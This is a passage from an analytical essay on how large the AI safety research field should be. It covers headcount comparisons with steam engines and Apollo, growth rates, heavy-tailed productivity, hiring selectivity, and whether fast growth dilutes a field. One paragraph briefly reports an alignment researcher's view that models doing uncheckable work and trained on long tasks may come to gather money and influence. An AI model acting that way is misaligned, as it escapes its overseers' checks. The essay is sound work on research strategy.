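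Woods and Ace's target of, say, 20,000 people for 30 years falls between the last two rows and is about a sixth the size of Apollo. A target in the thousands fits the third row if the work has to be finished in about ten years.

These headcounts are very loose. The steam figure covers only safety work, while the Apollo figure covers everything needed to reach the Moon. If a tenth of the Apollo effort went into safety, the comparable headcounts would be a tenth as large. About two-thirds of the steam figure is boiler inspection, which is closer to auditing than to research. The rest comes to between 2,600 and 9,500 researcher-years, which AI safety has probably already matched. The inspection estimate is 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years, but 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years would supply 22,500 to 67,500. If the number of inspectors grew steadily from zero, the total would be half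 that, and the top of the estimate would still be too low.

One reader objected that a researcher-year in the 2020s achieves more than one in the 1800s, because tools are better and results spread faster. The author replied that the 10% guess is based mostly on the past five years of progress and so already accounts for this. That answers the objection for the third row of the table, but not for the comparison with steam engines or Apollo.

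### Where alignment falls on the scale

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the Apollo level is still very possible. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that if developers only have to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect, the problem is at the steam engine level or below. But he thought the field had not yet met the hard part, because people could still check what models were doing by reading records of their work, and the misaligned behavior found so far had been easy to recognize. He expects trouble when models do work that people can't check, and when companies train them on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, that reward gathering money and influence. He was somewhat skeptical that alignment is at the P versus NP level, but thought it could come close.

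*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* rates alignment as less difficult than the Apollo program, partly because investors are betting heavily that companies can build AGI and control it, while nobody made a comparable bet on rockets in 1954. This is weak evidence, because investors can expect to make money from AGI without knowing how hard it is to align, and their enthusiasm mostly reflects progress in capabilities.

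If alignment is at the P versus NP level of difficulty, hiring 10,000 researchers would do little good. The total effort required is in about the same range as for steam engine safety, but few people can do the work. Alignment would be at this level if most current research turned out to be useless for AI much smarter than people, and if the solution depended on an abstract advance that only a handful of researchers could pursue. The estimates' author thinks clear evidence for this level would justify halting development before AGI, but doubts that alignment is like this, because safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another. If that is also true of AI, large numbers of people are useful, since someone has to design, test and repair each precaution.

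A large field could fail even if alignment is an easy problem. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes and is said to have crashed it into a wall. Engineers could learn from that mistake, but developers might not get a second chance with a superintelligent AI. Some readers replied that Olah's steam engine level already assumes a problem that people can solve by trial and error. Either way, 20,000 researcher-years spread over two centuries, with accidents to learn from, are not equivalent to 20,000 researcher-years in one decade.

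Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the difficulty in terms of time and retries. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he wasn't claiming any of the problems he listed would be impossible for human science if it had 100 years and unlimited retries. His worry is that people will have to succeed on the first critical try. He gives no headcount, which would be of little use to someone who thinks time and retries are what's lacking.

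### Why many writers give no number

Many people who want the field to grow never say how large it should be. They argue that the problem is neglected, meaning that few people work on it relative to its importance, so one more person makes an unusually large difference. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, writes that an extra person has the most impact on a problem that is big, solvable and neglected. He uses this to compare causes. The world spends about $1.6 trillion a year on climate finance but probably less than $10 billion on preventing the worst pandemics, so he expects additional work on pandemics to go further.

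In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) applies the argument to AI. The organization estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important AI risks. Qureshi compares this with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organization with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. She calls the AI figure far lower than is warranted but doesn't say what would be enough. Todd is also confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. If these estimates are right, a target of a few thousand may already have been met, at least under a broad definition of the work.

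The neglectedness argument doesn't depend on a target size for the field. Suppose each doubling of the field adds the same benefit, which is a common assumption about research. The value of one more person is then V/N, where N is the number of people in the field and V is a constant that reflects how important and solvable the problem is. When the field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the value of an extra person falls by 90%. Someone choosing a career only has to know whether V/N is still higher than the value of their work on the next-best problem.

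By the same formula, the field should stop growing when V/N = m, or at N = V/m people. If V is ten times larger, so is the ideal field, and nobody has estimated V or m well enough to tell whether the ideal is 5,000 people or 50,000. The comparison with environmental groups doesn't help, because the world may have too many or too few people working on the environment. The argument therefore supports growth from a field of 1,000, and probably from one of 3,000, but doesn't show how large the field should become.

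### How long it would take to reach 10,000

McAleese's corrected 2025 count is 604 technical FTEs, and his growth rate is 21% a year. From that base, a field growing at an annual rate g takes ln(T/604) / ln(1 + g) years to reach a larger target T.

| Target | Years at 21% growth | Years at 50% growth | Annual growth needed to get there in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8 | 4 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 7 | 155% |
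| 30,000 | 20 | 10 | 268% |

At its recent growth rate of 21% a year, the technical field would reach 10,000 people around 2040. To get there in three years, it would have to grow from about 600 to 1,500, then to 3,900 and then to 10,000. The last year alone would require about 6,100 new researchers, more than twice the number that all the technical fellowships together were expected to graduate in 2026. If 3,000 people already do this work, rather than 600, the field would reach 10,000 in about six years at 21% growth.

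When a field starts growing faster, its accumulated work grows more slowly than its headcount because most of the new people arrive late. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calculates that five more years of 20% annual growth would multiply both the field's size and its accumulated work by about 2.5, so a problem that is 10% solved today would be 25% solved. With 50% annual growth, the field would be 7.6 times as large after five years, but its accumulated work would only quadruple, bringing the problem to 40% solved.

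Extending that calculation to 100% gives a rough target. If the field has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years while growing 20% a year, it now has about 1,800 people by the author's broad definition. It would finish in about 12.6 years with 18,000 people at 20% growth, or in about 7.5 years with 38,000 at 50% growth. Both headcounts are in Woods and Ace's range, but they depend on a gut feeling about the 10% and assume that output rises in proportion to headcount.

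The author recommends 50% growth and thinks it is achievable, since some startups grow that fast for years. Applications to MATS rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 for summer 2024, and applications to MARS, another training program, doubled from 319 to 658 during 2025. The author thinks growth is limited by funding, not by a lack of candidates or mentors. The application figures support the claim about candidates, but the claim about mentors is doubtful because there is a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise.

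### Machine learning consultancies as a source of people

Hiring people who already have the technical skills would avoid some of the training. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in IT consultancies, which do technical work for clients under contract. They screened 2,121 organizations and kept 403 that offered machine learning services. Together, these employed about 3.3 million people. The team searched the employees' LinkedIn profiles for people who could, for instance, build and train a language model from scratch or turn a research paper into working code.

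Keyword searches and three AI models classified the profiles, and a statistical model combined the results. The central estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. About four-fifths of them worked at 81 of the firms, and the method found nobody at 126 firms.

The interval is wide because the final figure depends heavily on what the researchers assumed in advance about how rare such skills are. On 585 profiles labelled by human reviewers, the combined method found 79% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted about 7% of the others. At that rate, it would wrongly accept more than 200,000 of 3.3 million people. The researchers assumed that 10% of staff were qualified at firms with fewer than 100 people, and 0.1% at those with more than 10,000. These assumptions may be too strict for companies with many experts. When the team tried the method on AI developers,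 it found 9 qualified people among Anthropic's 2,000 employees and 96 among OpenAI's 6,500. The researchers attribute the worst results partly to the AI models not having read some companies' profiles, but the models had read OpenAI's.

Schons and colleagues also gave some firms a practical test. They approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the list of 403, and received 20 applications. In July and August 2025, eight companies took part in a three-day trial that involved adding a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge to an existing research codebase. Three scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. Rates ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, though two firms worked for free. Two AI agents, based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only 30% to 40% on the same task, but those were 2025 models, so their scores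 are weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

The trial shows that some consultancies can do demanding safety engineering at short notice, but not how many, because the eight firms had volunteered and passed a selection process. Even if all 1,121 people switched to safety full time, the technical field would grow from about 600 to 1,700, still far from 10,000. The consultancies also wanted someone from outside, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and direct the research, so such contracts would increase demand for the field's scarcest people.

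## The case that a few exceptional researchers matter more than headcount

Some of the people who worry most about AI expect a few exceptional researchers to make nearly all the progress that matters. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat one researcher-year as roughly equal to another, as setting a target of 10,000 people does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of this view. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he describes a field of people who mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and he expects that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He thinks the field lacks the ability to notice fatal problems without someone else pointing them out, and he doesn't know how to teach it. He doesn't think paying $5 million each to proven geniuses from other fields would work either, because they proved themselves where results quickly show who is right, and alignment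 lacks that feedback. As evidence, he notes that after two decades he was still the person writing the list of problems, although he had tried hard to find a replacement.

This evidence is weak. Other researchers may not have wanted to write such a list, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that some may have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly. In the discussion of MIRI's list, one reader praised *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how a trained model could acquire its own goals, but guessed that Yudkowsky saw it as a presentable version of an older idea. Few researchers in any science would qualify as original by such a strict standard.

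Yudkowsky would welcome a much larger field if it consisted of different people. In the worlds he imagines surviving, half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. He concedes that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading have better odds than a random person, especially if they are still in their twenties.

*The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, uses two imagined newcomers, Alice and Bob, to suggest how a field could fill up with the wrong people. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows, realizes after a few months that she has made no headway, and leaves for governance. Bob works on having models debate each other and gets some small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a whole field, most of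 the people left will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth thinks making progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He blames the shortage of such people on recruiting through university clubs, which brought in ordinary science and engineering students. He has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study.

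One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth dismisses is a sensible preference for problems people can solve, and thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from early 2026, that the median fellow is 27, about 15% have a PhD, and 20% have no bachelor's degree. Most are therefore neither undergraduates nor postdocs, though Wentworth cares about skill rather than degrees and has only an undergraduate degree himself.

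Many people could also meet Wentworth's standard. Universities employ thousands of physics postdocs, so someone who agreed with him could still want a field of several thousand people and recruit them from physics departments.

### Can many ordinary researchers replace an exceptional one?

The argument claims that productivity is heavy-tailed, meaning a small share of researchers produces a large share of the output, and that hiring more average researchers can't replace the top ones. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If a top researcher produces 20 times the average, 20 average researchers produce the same amount, and a funder can compare the cost of finding the one with the cost of hiring the 20.

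The top researchers are irreplaceable only if they can do something that the others can't do at all. Wentworth believes this is true of the hard problems, where he says most people see no way forward and turn to something easier. If he is right, adding more of these people won't produce more progress on the hard problems.

Even then, headcount can matter, because a larger field is more likely to include the right person. Suppose one entrant in 1,000 can make headway on the hard problems. A field of 600 has a 45% chance of including at least one such person, and a field of 5,000 has a 99% chance. More entrants are useless only if they come from a group where nobody has the ability, or if funders already know who the exceptional people are and can hire them directly.

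### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

The usual model of unequal output is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. It arises when output is the product of many independent factors, such as skill, effort and choice of problem. Write a researcher's output as exp(σZ), where Z follows the standard bell curve and σ determines how unequal people are. The average output is exp(σ²/2). The people with Z above a cutoff z contribute exp(σ²/2) × Φ(σ − z) to that average, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the share of all output that comes from the people above the cutoff:

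share = Φ(σ − z)

The cutoff for the top 10% is z = 1.28, so with σ = 1 they produce Φ(−0.28), or 39% of the total. For the top 1%, z is 2.33 and the share is 9%. The table also gives the output of the best person in a random group, as a multiple of the median researcher's output. (Half of all such groups would have a better best person, and half a worse one.)

| σ | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% | Best of 100 people | Best of 1,000 people |
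|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 3% | 3.4 × median | 4.9 × median |
| 1 | 39% | 9% | 12 × median | 24 × median |
| 1.5 | 59% | 20% | 40 × median | 120 × median |

In a field of 604 people, McAleese's 2025 count, the top 1% is six people. If output is lognormally distributed with σ = 1.5, losing those six would reduce the field's output by a fifth. Replacing them would take about 120 researchers of average output, or about 380 of median output, because the most productive few raise the average to three times the median.

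The formula can also test the claim that a few dozen people do most of the work. Thirty people are 5% of 604, and they would produce more than half the output only if σ were above about 1.64.

A heavy tail is also an argument against small, selective fields if nobody can tell in advance who will be exceptional, because the only way to get more exceptional people is then to admit more entrants. Extra entrants add more when researchers are more unequal. Increasing a group from 100 to 1,000 makes its best member about 1.4 times as productive if σ = 0.5, and three times as productive if σ = 1.5. This assumes the newcomers are as good on average as the people already there, which may be optimistic, because the most capable and motivated people may have joined early.

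### How unequal scientists are

The idea that a few scientists produce most of the work goes back at least to 1926, when the statistician Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of scientists who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². Under this rule, known as Lotka's law, about 60% of authors publish only one paper. But this includes everyone who ever published, even students who left research soon afterwards, so it exaggerates the differences between career researchers.

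O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes and concluded that individual performance follows a power law rather than a bell curve. A power law has an even heavier tail than the lognormal. Critics replied that the result depends on what is measured. Beck and colleagues (2014), for instance, found thin tails in how long call-center workers spend on a call and in how many points basketball players score per minute.

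Daniel and Todd reviewed this literature in *How much does performance differ between people*. They gave the dispute little weight because they doubted the statistics behind the more specific claims, and they thought it more useful to ask how much of the total comes from the top 10% or 1%. Most of the figures below are from their review, which took them mainly from curves other researchers had fitted to data.

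| Measure | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers in *Nature*, divided among co-authors | 51% | 26% |
| Papers in *Nature*, divided among co-authors | 38% | 14% |
| Citations over a physicist's career | 34% | 7% |
| Papers over a physicist's career | 24% | 4% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook (corrected) | 16% | 1.8% |

The figure in the last row is a correction. Daniel and Todd put the top 1% of workers in such jobs at 3.7% of output, which they noted was close to the 4% for scientists' papers. But they also report that workers at the 99th percentile produce 1.7 times the median, and those at the 99.99th percentile 2.2 times. If hardly any workers produce more than 2.2 times the median, the top 1% can't produce much more than 2% of the total. The mean and spread they report give 1.8%, so their figure seems to be about twice what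 it should be. Scientists therefore differ from each other a good deal more than cooks do, contrary to what their review suggests.

The physicists' citations correspond to a σ of about 0.87, roughly half the σ at which a few dozen people would produce most of a field's output. The *Nature* figures are closer to that level, but they cover one very selective journal. The citation figure leaves out scientists with below-average citations.

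Heavy tails are often explained by abilities multiplying together, which requires either many abilities or very large differences between people. One reader of *How much does performance differ between people* multiplied two traits that each vary as much as IQ scores, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The top 1% of people then produced only 1.6% of total output. Reaching σ = 1, where σ is the standard deviation of log output, would take about 44 independent traits like these. The 15% spread is arbitrary because IQ points don't measure amounts of anything, but the calculation shows that multiplying talent by effort is not enough by itself to make a tail heavy.

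### Ability, luck and the number of papers

The physicists' figures come from Sinatra and colleagues (2016), who used more than 450,000 papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They kept the 2,887 scientists who published for at least 20 years, wrote at least ten papers, and never went more than five years without publishing. In their model, the citations a paper receives equal Q × p, where Q is a constant for each scientist and p is luck, drawn separately for each paper from a distribution that all scientists share.

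For a single paper, luck matters more than Q. Over a whole career, luck largely averages out, and the remaining differences come from Q and the number of papers each scientist wrote. The researchers statistically rejected a simpler model in which all scientists had the same Q.

Daniel and Todd's figures don't support their conclusion that Q, which they call an ability factor, is the main reason career citations differ so much. In the model, doubling either Q or the number of papers doubles a scientist's expected citations. The number of papers varies more between scientists, with the top 1% writing 4% of them, while the top 1% by Q have 3.1% of the total Q. So at least half of the lasting inequality seems to come from how much people publish, and additional researchers can supply published work more easily than rare ability.

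Q may not measure only ability, either. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) modifies an older model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so that heavily cited papers collect more citations. The original model conflicts with Sinatra and colleagues' findings, but the modified version can reproduce them without assuming differences in talent. A scientist's Q might also be high because they have a famous employer or work in a popular subfield.

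Citation counts exaggerate differences in the value of researchers' work for a similar reason. One of Daniel and Todd's readers observed that researchers all tend to cite the same paper even when the next best is nearly as good. Another asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a scientist with 1,000 times the citations. If the funder backed a slightly weaker scientist instead, the work would probably be only slightly worse, and the best scientist could still build on it.

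Sinatra and colleagues also found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any paper they publish, from the first to the last. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) refined this by finding periods of unusually high impact within careers. Top papers therefore tend to cluster, but the clusters start at random points in a career.

This is a problem for a plan that relies on a few exceptional people during a short period. The median physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers. If a researcher writes three papers in the years that matter, there is about an 11% chance that one of them is their best. Of 30 exceptional researchers, only about three would do their best work in time. The rest would still do better work than most people, but a larger group would give the field more chances at an outstanding result.

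### Can anyone pick them in advance?

Past output can be very unequal even if future output is unpredictable. As 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) explains, a lottery has very unequal results although every ticket had the same chance of winning. A funder who wants to back a few exceptional people needs to be able to tell beforehand who they are likely to be.

The lognormal model can take this into account. Suppose selectors see a signal, such as a test score or a reference, whose correlation with the logarithm of later output is ρ. If they rank candidates by the signal, the top group will go on to produce this share of the total:

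share = Φ(ρσ − z)

Imperfect prediction has the same effect as making people less unequal. With σ = 1.5, selectors with perfect foresight who chose a tenth of the candidates would get 59% of the output. With a correlation of 0.5 they would get 30%, and with 0.1 only 13%, hardly better than the 10% from choosing at random.

Scientific talent seems partly predictable. In mathematics, each additional point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. A ten-point gap would mean about 55% more citations. Sinatra and colleagues could also predict scientists' later citation records fairly well from their first 20 or 50 papers. But part of that accuracy comes from predicting further citations of papers the scientists had already written, which is easier than predicting the quality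 of new ones. Daniel and Todd think a reliable estimate of Q takes about 15 years of publications. Few people in AI safety have worked on it for that long, and a 27-year-old fellow has no comparable record in any field.

Reviewing grant applications is closer to what funders of safety research do. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, studied 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health that reviewers had ranked in the top 20% of applications. The reviewers' scores explained about 1% of the variation in the grants' productivity, a correlation of about 0.1. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. If reviewers could have funded only half of these applications, they would have chosen 58% of the more-cited half, compared with 50% in a lottery.

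Clancy's *What does peer review know* is somewhat more favorable to reviewers. He prefers an earlier analysis of the larger set of grants these came from, because it used the logarithm of citations, which suits such skewed data better. In that analysis, better scores went with more citations even among applicants who looked similar on paper. The highest-ranked proposals were about twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to produce a paper in the top 0.1% by citations. Clancy doesn't find this impressive, because he would have expected accurate reviewers to achieve roughly a tenfold difference.

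He also describes how an economic stimulus law in 2009 paid for proposals that the institutes would normally have rejected. These had a 4% chance of producing a paper in the most-cited 5% of the group, compared with 7% for normally funded proposals. The reviewers had ranked the better proposals higher on average, but funding only those above the usual cutoff would have lost many good papers.

Reviewers are better at recognizing bad proposals than at ranking good ones. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can distinguish sound applications from seriously flawed ones. The reader comments on *How much does performance differ between people* include a similar result from a Canadian program that rated inventions. 55% of the inventions with the highest rating succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did.

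This suggests rejecting the clearly unsuitable applicants and then admitting as many of the rest as possible. *Research Funding* proposes a modified lottery for grants on this basis. MATS accepts about 7% of the people who complete its full application, according to The Cognitive Revolution's interview. If its selectors, like the grant reviewers, can recognize the top 20% but not rank the people within it, MATS turns away almost two equally promising applicants for each one it takes. Its selectors may do better, because some mentors give applicants a ten-hour research task that resembles the actual work.

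A selection process can do worse than a lottery if it favors safe choices. If researchers' output follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5, a random entrant's expected output is three times the median. A committee that avoided failures by choosing people with ordinary prospects would get something close to the median. Yudkowsky and Wentworth both accuse the field's funders of rewarding visible but unimportant results. If they are right, funders should probably take more chances on unusual applicants, which is hard to do while funding only a few people.

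80,000 Hours still concludes that predictable differences are large in research. It estimates that someone who moves to a field where they would be at the 90th or 95th percentile, instead of the 80th, could have several times the expected output. The physicists' data suggest a smaller gain. Compared with a scientist at the 80th percentile, one at the 90th had about 1.5 times as many citations and one at the 95th had about twice as many, even though these figures are retrospective and include luck. After their review, Daniel and Todd were a little less confident that predicted performance is very heavy-tailed in many fields.

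### Why employers reject so many applicants

People who hire safety researchers behave as if quality mattered much more than numbers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who wanted independent people and found research taste the hardest skill to hire for. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and judge what to do next without constant guidance. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that employers have money and a clear need for staff but say most applicants are "not at our bar".

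The employers attribute their selectivity to the shortage of supervisors, which weakens the support it seems to give Yudkowsky and Wentworth. Suppose a senior researcher produces ten units of work a year, and supervising a new hire takes a tenth of their time. The hire has to produce more than one unit to be worth hiring. The organization should reject a capable researcher who would produce 0.8 units, but it should hire the same person if supervision took half as much time. The hiring bar therefore depends partly on how scarce supervisors are, and a high bar doesn't show that rejected applicants couldn't do useful research.

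Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, was doubling. They could hardly grow this fast if only a few dozen people in the world were good enough. But some of the growth may come from teams hiring each other's staff, which would add nobody to the field.

Employers have trouble recognizing independence as well. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. They give little weight to academic references, because every professor praises their students, and rely instead on people they trust who have worked with the candidate. This probably reduces bad hires, but it also favors candidates who already know someone in the field. Some employers suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let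 them try out four to five times as many people. Employers would be likely to suggest this if they believed that candidates differ greatly and that applications reveal little.

MATS describes these findings as impressions rather than the results of a quantitative study, and it has an interest in them because it trains people for these jobs.

### Theory, experiments and engineering

Yudkowsky and Wentworth are mostly thinking of theoretical work, or at least of problems that nobody knows how to begin solving. But much of the safety work of 2025 and 2026 consists of building software, running experiments on models and analyzing the results. There are reasons to expect researchers' contributions to differ less in this kind of work.

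80,000 Hours points out that output tends to be heavy-tailed when a task has many steps that all have to go right, and fairly thin-tailed when the results of separate steps add up. Suppose a proof has 20 steps. A researcher who gets each step right 95% of the time completes the proof 36% of the time, about three times as often as one with a 90% success rate, who completes it 12% of the time. If the same two people ran 20 separate tests of a model, they would complete 19 and 18 on average.

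Real experiments fall somewhere in between. A large set of tests is worth little if it answers the wrong question, so whoever chooses the question multiplies the value of everyone's work. After that, additional people can do much of the work. The trial of machine learning consultancies suggests that the engineering skill required is not extremely rare.

Good experimental work may also be easier to recognize than good theoretical work. In *The median researcher problem*, Wentworth claimed that average researchers largely determine which ideas spread in a field, so a small community of unusually competent people can fairly easily outperform the whole field. One reader replied that this depends on how visible quality is. Engineers copy whoever builds the best machine, because everyone can see whether it flies. A safety method that measurably reduces a model's bad behavior can spread the same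 way. Wentworth's worry is more plausible for theoretical arguments about AI much smarter than people, because they can't be tested like this yet.

MATS sorts technical researchers into connectors, who start new lines of research, and iterators, who advance existing ones through experiments. Kidd said iterators make up most of the field and most of the demand for new staff. Employers rarely advertise for connectors, because good ones are usually already well known and often run an organization. He also said that dozens of connectors had probably come through MATS. That would be at least 5% of its 446 alumni, a much higher rate than Yudkowsky's account suggests, although Kidd's standard is lower and he has reason to be generous.

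AI tools may be widening the gap between experienced and inexperienced people in experimental work. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents than beginners do, because they notice when the agent's code is badly designed. Beginners often accept the bad code, they said, and build something that someone else has to rewrite. Most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. If everyone can run experiments easily, the differences between researchers depend more on which experiments they choose.

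This is a forecast, and employers' earlier forecasts have barely been checked. A reader who asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up was told that nobody had formally assessed it but that the categories still seemed sound.

### The people around the best researchers

A large field can still be valuable even if a few people matter most, because the best researchers achieve more with help. MATS uses the term "amplifiers" for people who provide this help by managing projects, looking after junior staff and keeping a growing team working well together. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that organizations with about 10 to 30 staff need amplifiers more than any other type, and that good managers with enough research experience are hard to find.

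In the lognormal model with σ = 1, the average researcher in the top 1% produces about 15 times as much as the median researcher. A manager who takes over enough paperwork and supervision to raise that person's output by 20% therefore adds as much as three median researchers. Giving the same help to an unexceptional member of the top 10%, who produces perhaps five times the median, adds as much as one median researcher. The case for assigning other people to support the best researchers therefore gets stronger as differences in output grow.

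The scarcity of people with good research ideas limits the number of teams, and the size of the field also depends on how large each team can grow. Kidd mentioned one person on Anthropic's alignment science team who had 18 people reporting to them. If 60 researchers, about a tenth of the 2025 technical count, could each direct a team that size, the field could employ about 1,100 people. Teams of 50, with managers between the lead researcher and the rest, would raise that to about 3,000. Few lead researchers could personally guide 50 people, and some would rather work alone. Wentworth might add that a team can't help with a problem if its leader has made no progress on it.

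Even the few dozen exceptional researchers at the low end of the forecasts could therefore need a field of 1,000 or more people around them. Many of the others would be managers and engineers, whom a count of safety researchers could easily miss.

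## The case that the field can grow too fast

Hiring more people around the best researchers helps only if the newcomers don't get in their way. Some people in the field think fast growth can lower total progress. This claim is stronger than diminishing returns, where each added researcher contributes less than the one before but still contributes something. If they are right, a crash program to hire thousands of people could slow progress as well as waste money.

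Oliver Habryka made this case in his reply to Woods and Ace's call for tens of thousands of researchers. He argued that a company with a hard technical problem assigns its best people to it and supports them well, and almost never assigns 10,000. He thought nobody knew how to use 10,000 people on alignment while the field was still confused about the problem. He expected them to optimize measurable stand-ins for progress, as he thinks cognitive psychologists did with p-values, a standard measure of statistical significance. He added that many of the people most likely to make progress were busy dealing with newcomers. Top researchers often told him that their research environment had become worse, though he said this wasn't universal.

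Woods answered that under her plan for hundreds of small organizations, each person would deal with about as many colleagues as before. She found it hard to believe that more startups would mean less invention, even if a large company may be less inventive than a small one. She also thought it would be very surprising if the field's size at the time, about 150 researchers, happened to be ideal.

Habryka replied that small organizations still have to coordinate, because most newcomers need structure and mentoring and want to belong to a community. Alignment also lacks the rough measure of success that money gives startups.

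Woods's point about the number 150 answers a claim about size well, but Habryka's claim is mostly about speed and organization. A field could be better off with 5,000 people than with 150 and still suffer from growing to that size in three years. Habryka accepted that a research field could be organized to grow much larger, so he and Woods actually disagree about whether growth goes wrong by default.

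### Dilution of shared standards

Habryka returned to the subject in 2026 with a parable in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*. A scientist founds a promising field, and newcomers discover that they can publish flashy results on easier, related problems. She dislikes conflict and doesn't stop them. Twenty years later the original problems remain unsolved, and most of the early scientists have left.

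Weak work harms a field when it changes what the strong researchers do, for instance because weaker researchers come to control hiring and funding, or because good papers get lost among bad ones. A fall in average quality isn't enough to cause harm, because if the best 100 people go on working as before, another 900 weaker researchers can only add to the total. Alignment is more exposed to this harm than most fields, since people disagree about which results matter.

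*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the average quality of researchers may not fall as the field grows. Most smart people don't work on AI safety, and until recently the field had little standing in universities, so later entrants may be as good as earlier ones. It also predicts that growth will increase total impact even if the average falls, but this assumes that weaker researchers don't hold back stronger ones, which is the point in dispute.

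Silva found rapid growth in safety papers but very few on the topics most closely related to catastrophe. In the similar count of papers at three conferences, the share of safety papers with links to safety organizations or funders fell. These findings could mean that the field has been diluted, or that it has succeeded in spreading its concerns to ordinary computer science departments.

Measures of quality don't settle the question either. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that fellows of the training program have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, or about 49 per paper. These figures aren't broken down by year, so they can't show whether quality has declined, and citations are the kind of proxy that Habryka distrusts. A better test would be to have senior researchers rate papers from 2020 and 2025 without knowing the year of each.

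Habryka worried more specifically in 2026 that over half the field, weighted by talent, works at frontier developers, so opinions on how hard alignment is follow those companies' incentives. Unweighted counts give a lower share, between 15% and about 42% of technical staff, depending on whether the company figures are McAleese's or Olson's. But this complaint is about where people work, and adding researchers outside the companies would reduce the problem.

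### Conformity in large fields

Habryka expects large groups to push their members towards conformity strongly enough to cancel out many orders of magnitude of growth. His example was Covid-19, when governments mostly copied each other even though the world had far more countries and researchers able to try something new than in any earlier pandemic. The example concerns regulators more than scientists, though, and Habryka thought scientific innovation had probably been greater than in earlier pandemics.

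His evidence from alignment was the shortage of new agendas, but another participant saw an explosion of both groups and agendas. Nobody can settle this without an agreed list of agendas, because the answer depends on what counts as new. Habryka, for example, counted work on getting a model to reveal what it knows as a version of an older agenda on supervising AI. Woods suggested other explanations for the shortage, such as newcomers being told to defer to mentors, or pessimists finding every new idea unpromising.

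*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) offers much broader evidence, drawn from 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. Chu and Evans predicted that when a field publishes too many papers, overloaded readers turn to the ones that are already famous, and new ideas compete for attention so much that none gets enough to become established.

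They measured several outcomes, including a disruption index, D, which compares three groups of later papers:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means the paper has displaced the work it built on, and a score near −1 means researchers cite it together with that work.

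| Papers published in the field each year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in successive years | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | – | under 1 year |
| Share of new papers with D above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of new papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
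| Implied number of these highly disruptive papers | 88 | 360 | 600 |

In large fields, the same papers stay central for longer, and the few new papers that become central do so almost immediately. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

The last row, calculated from the one above it, makes these results look less alarming. A hundredfold increase in papers yields roughly seven times as many highly disruptive ones. Returns diminish steeply, but the total still rises. Chu and Evans use their results to argue that growth may slow fundamental progress, but these figures are not enough to support that claim.

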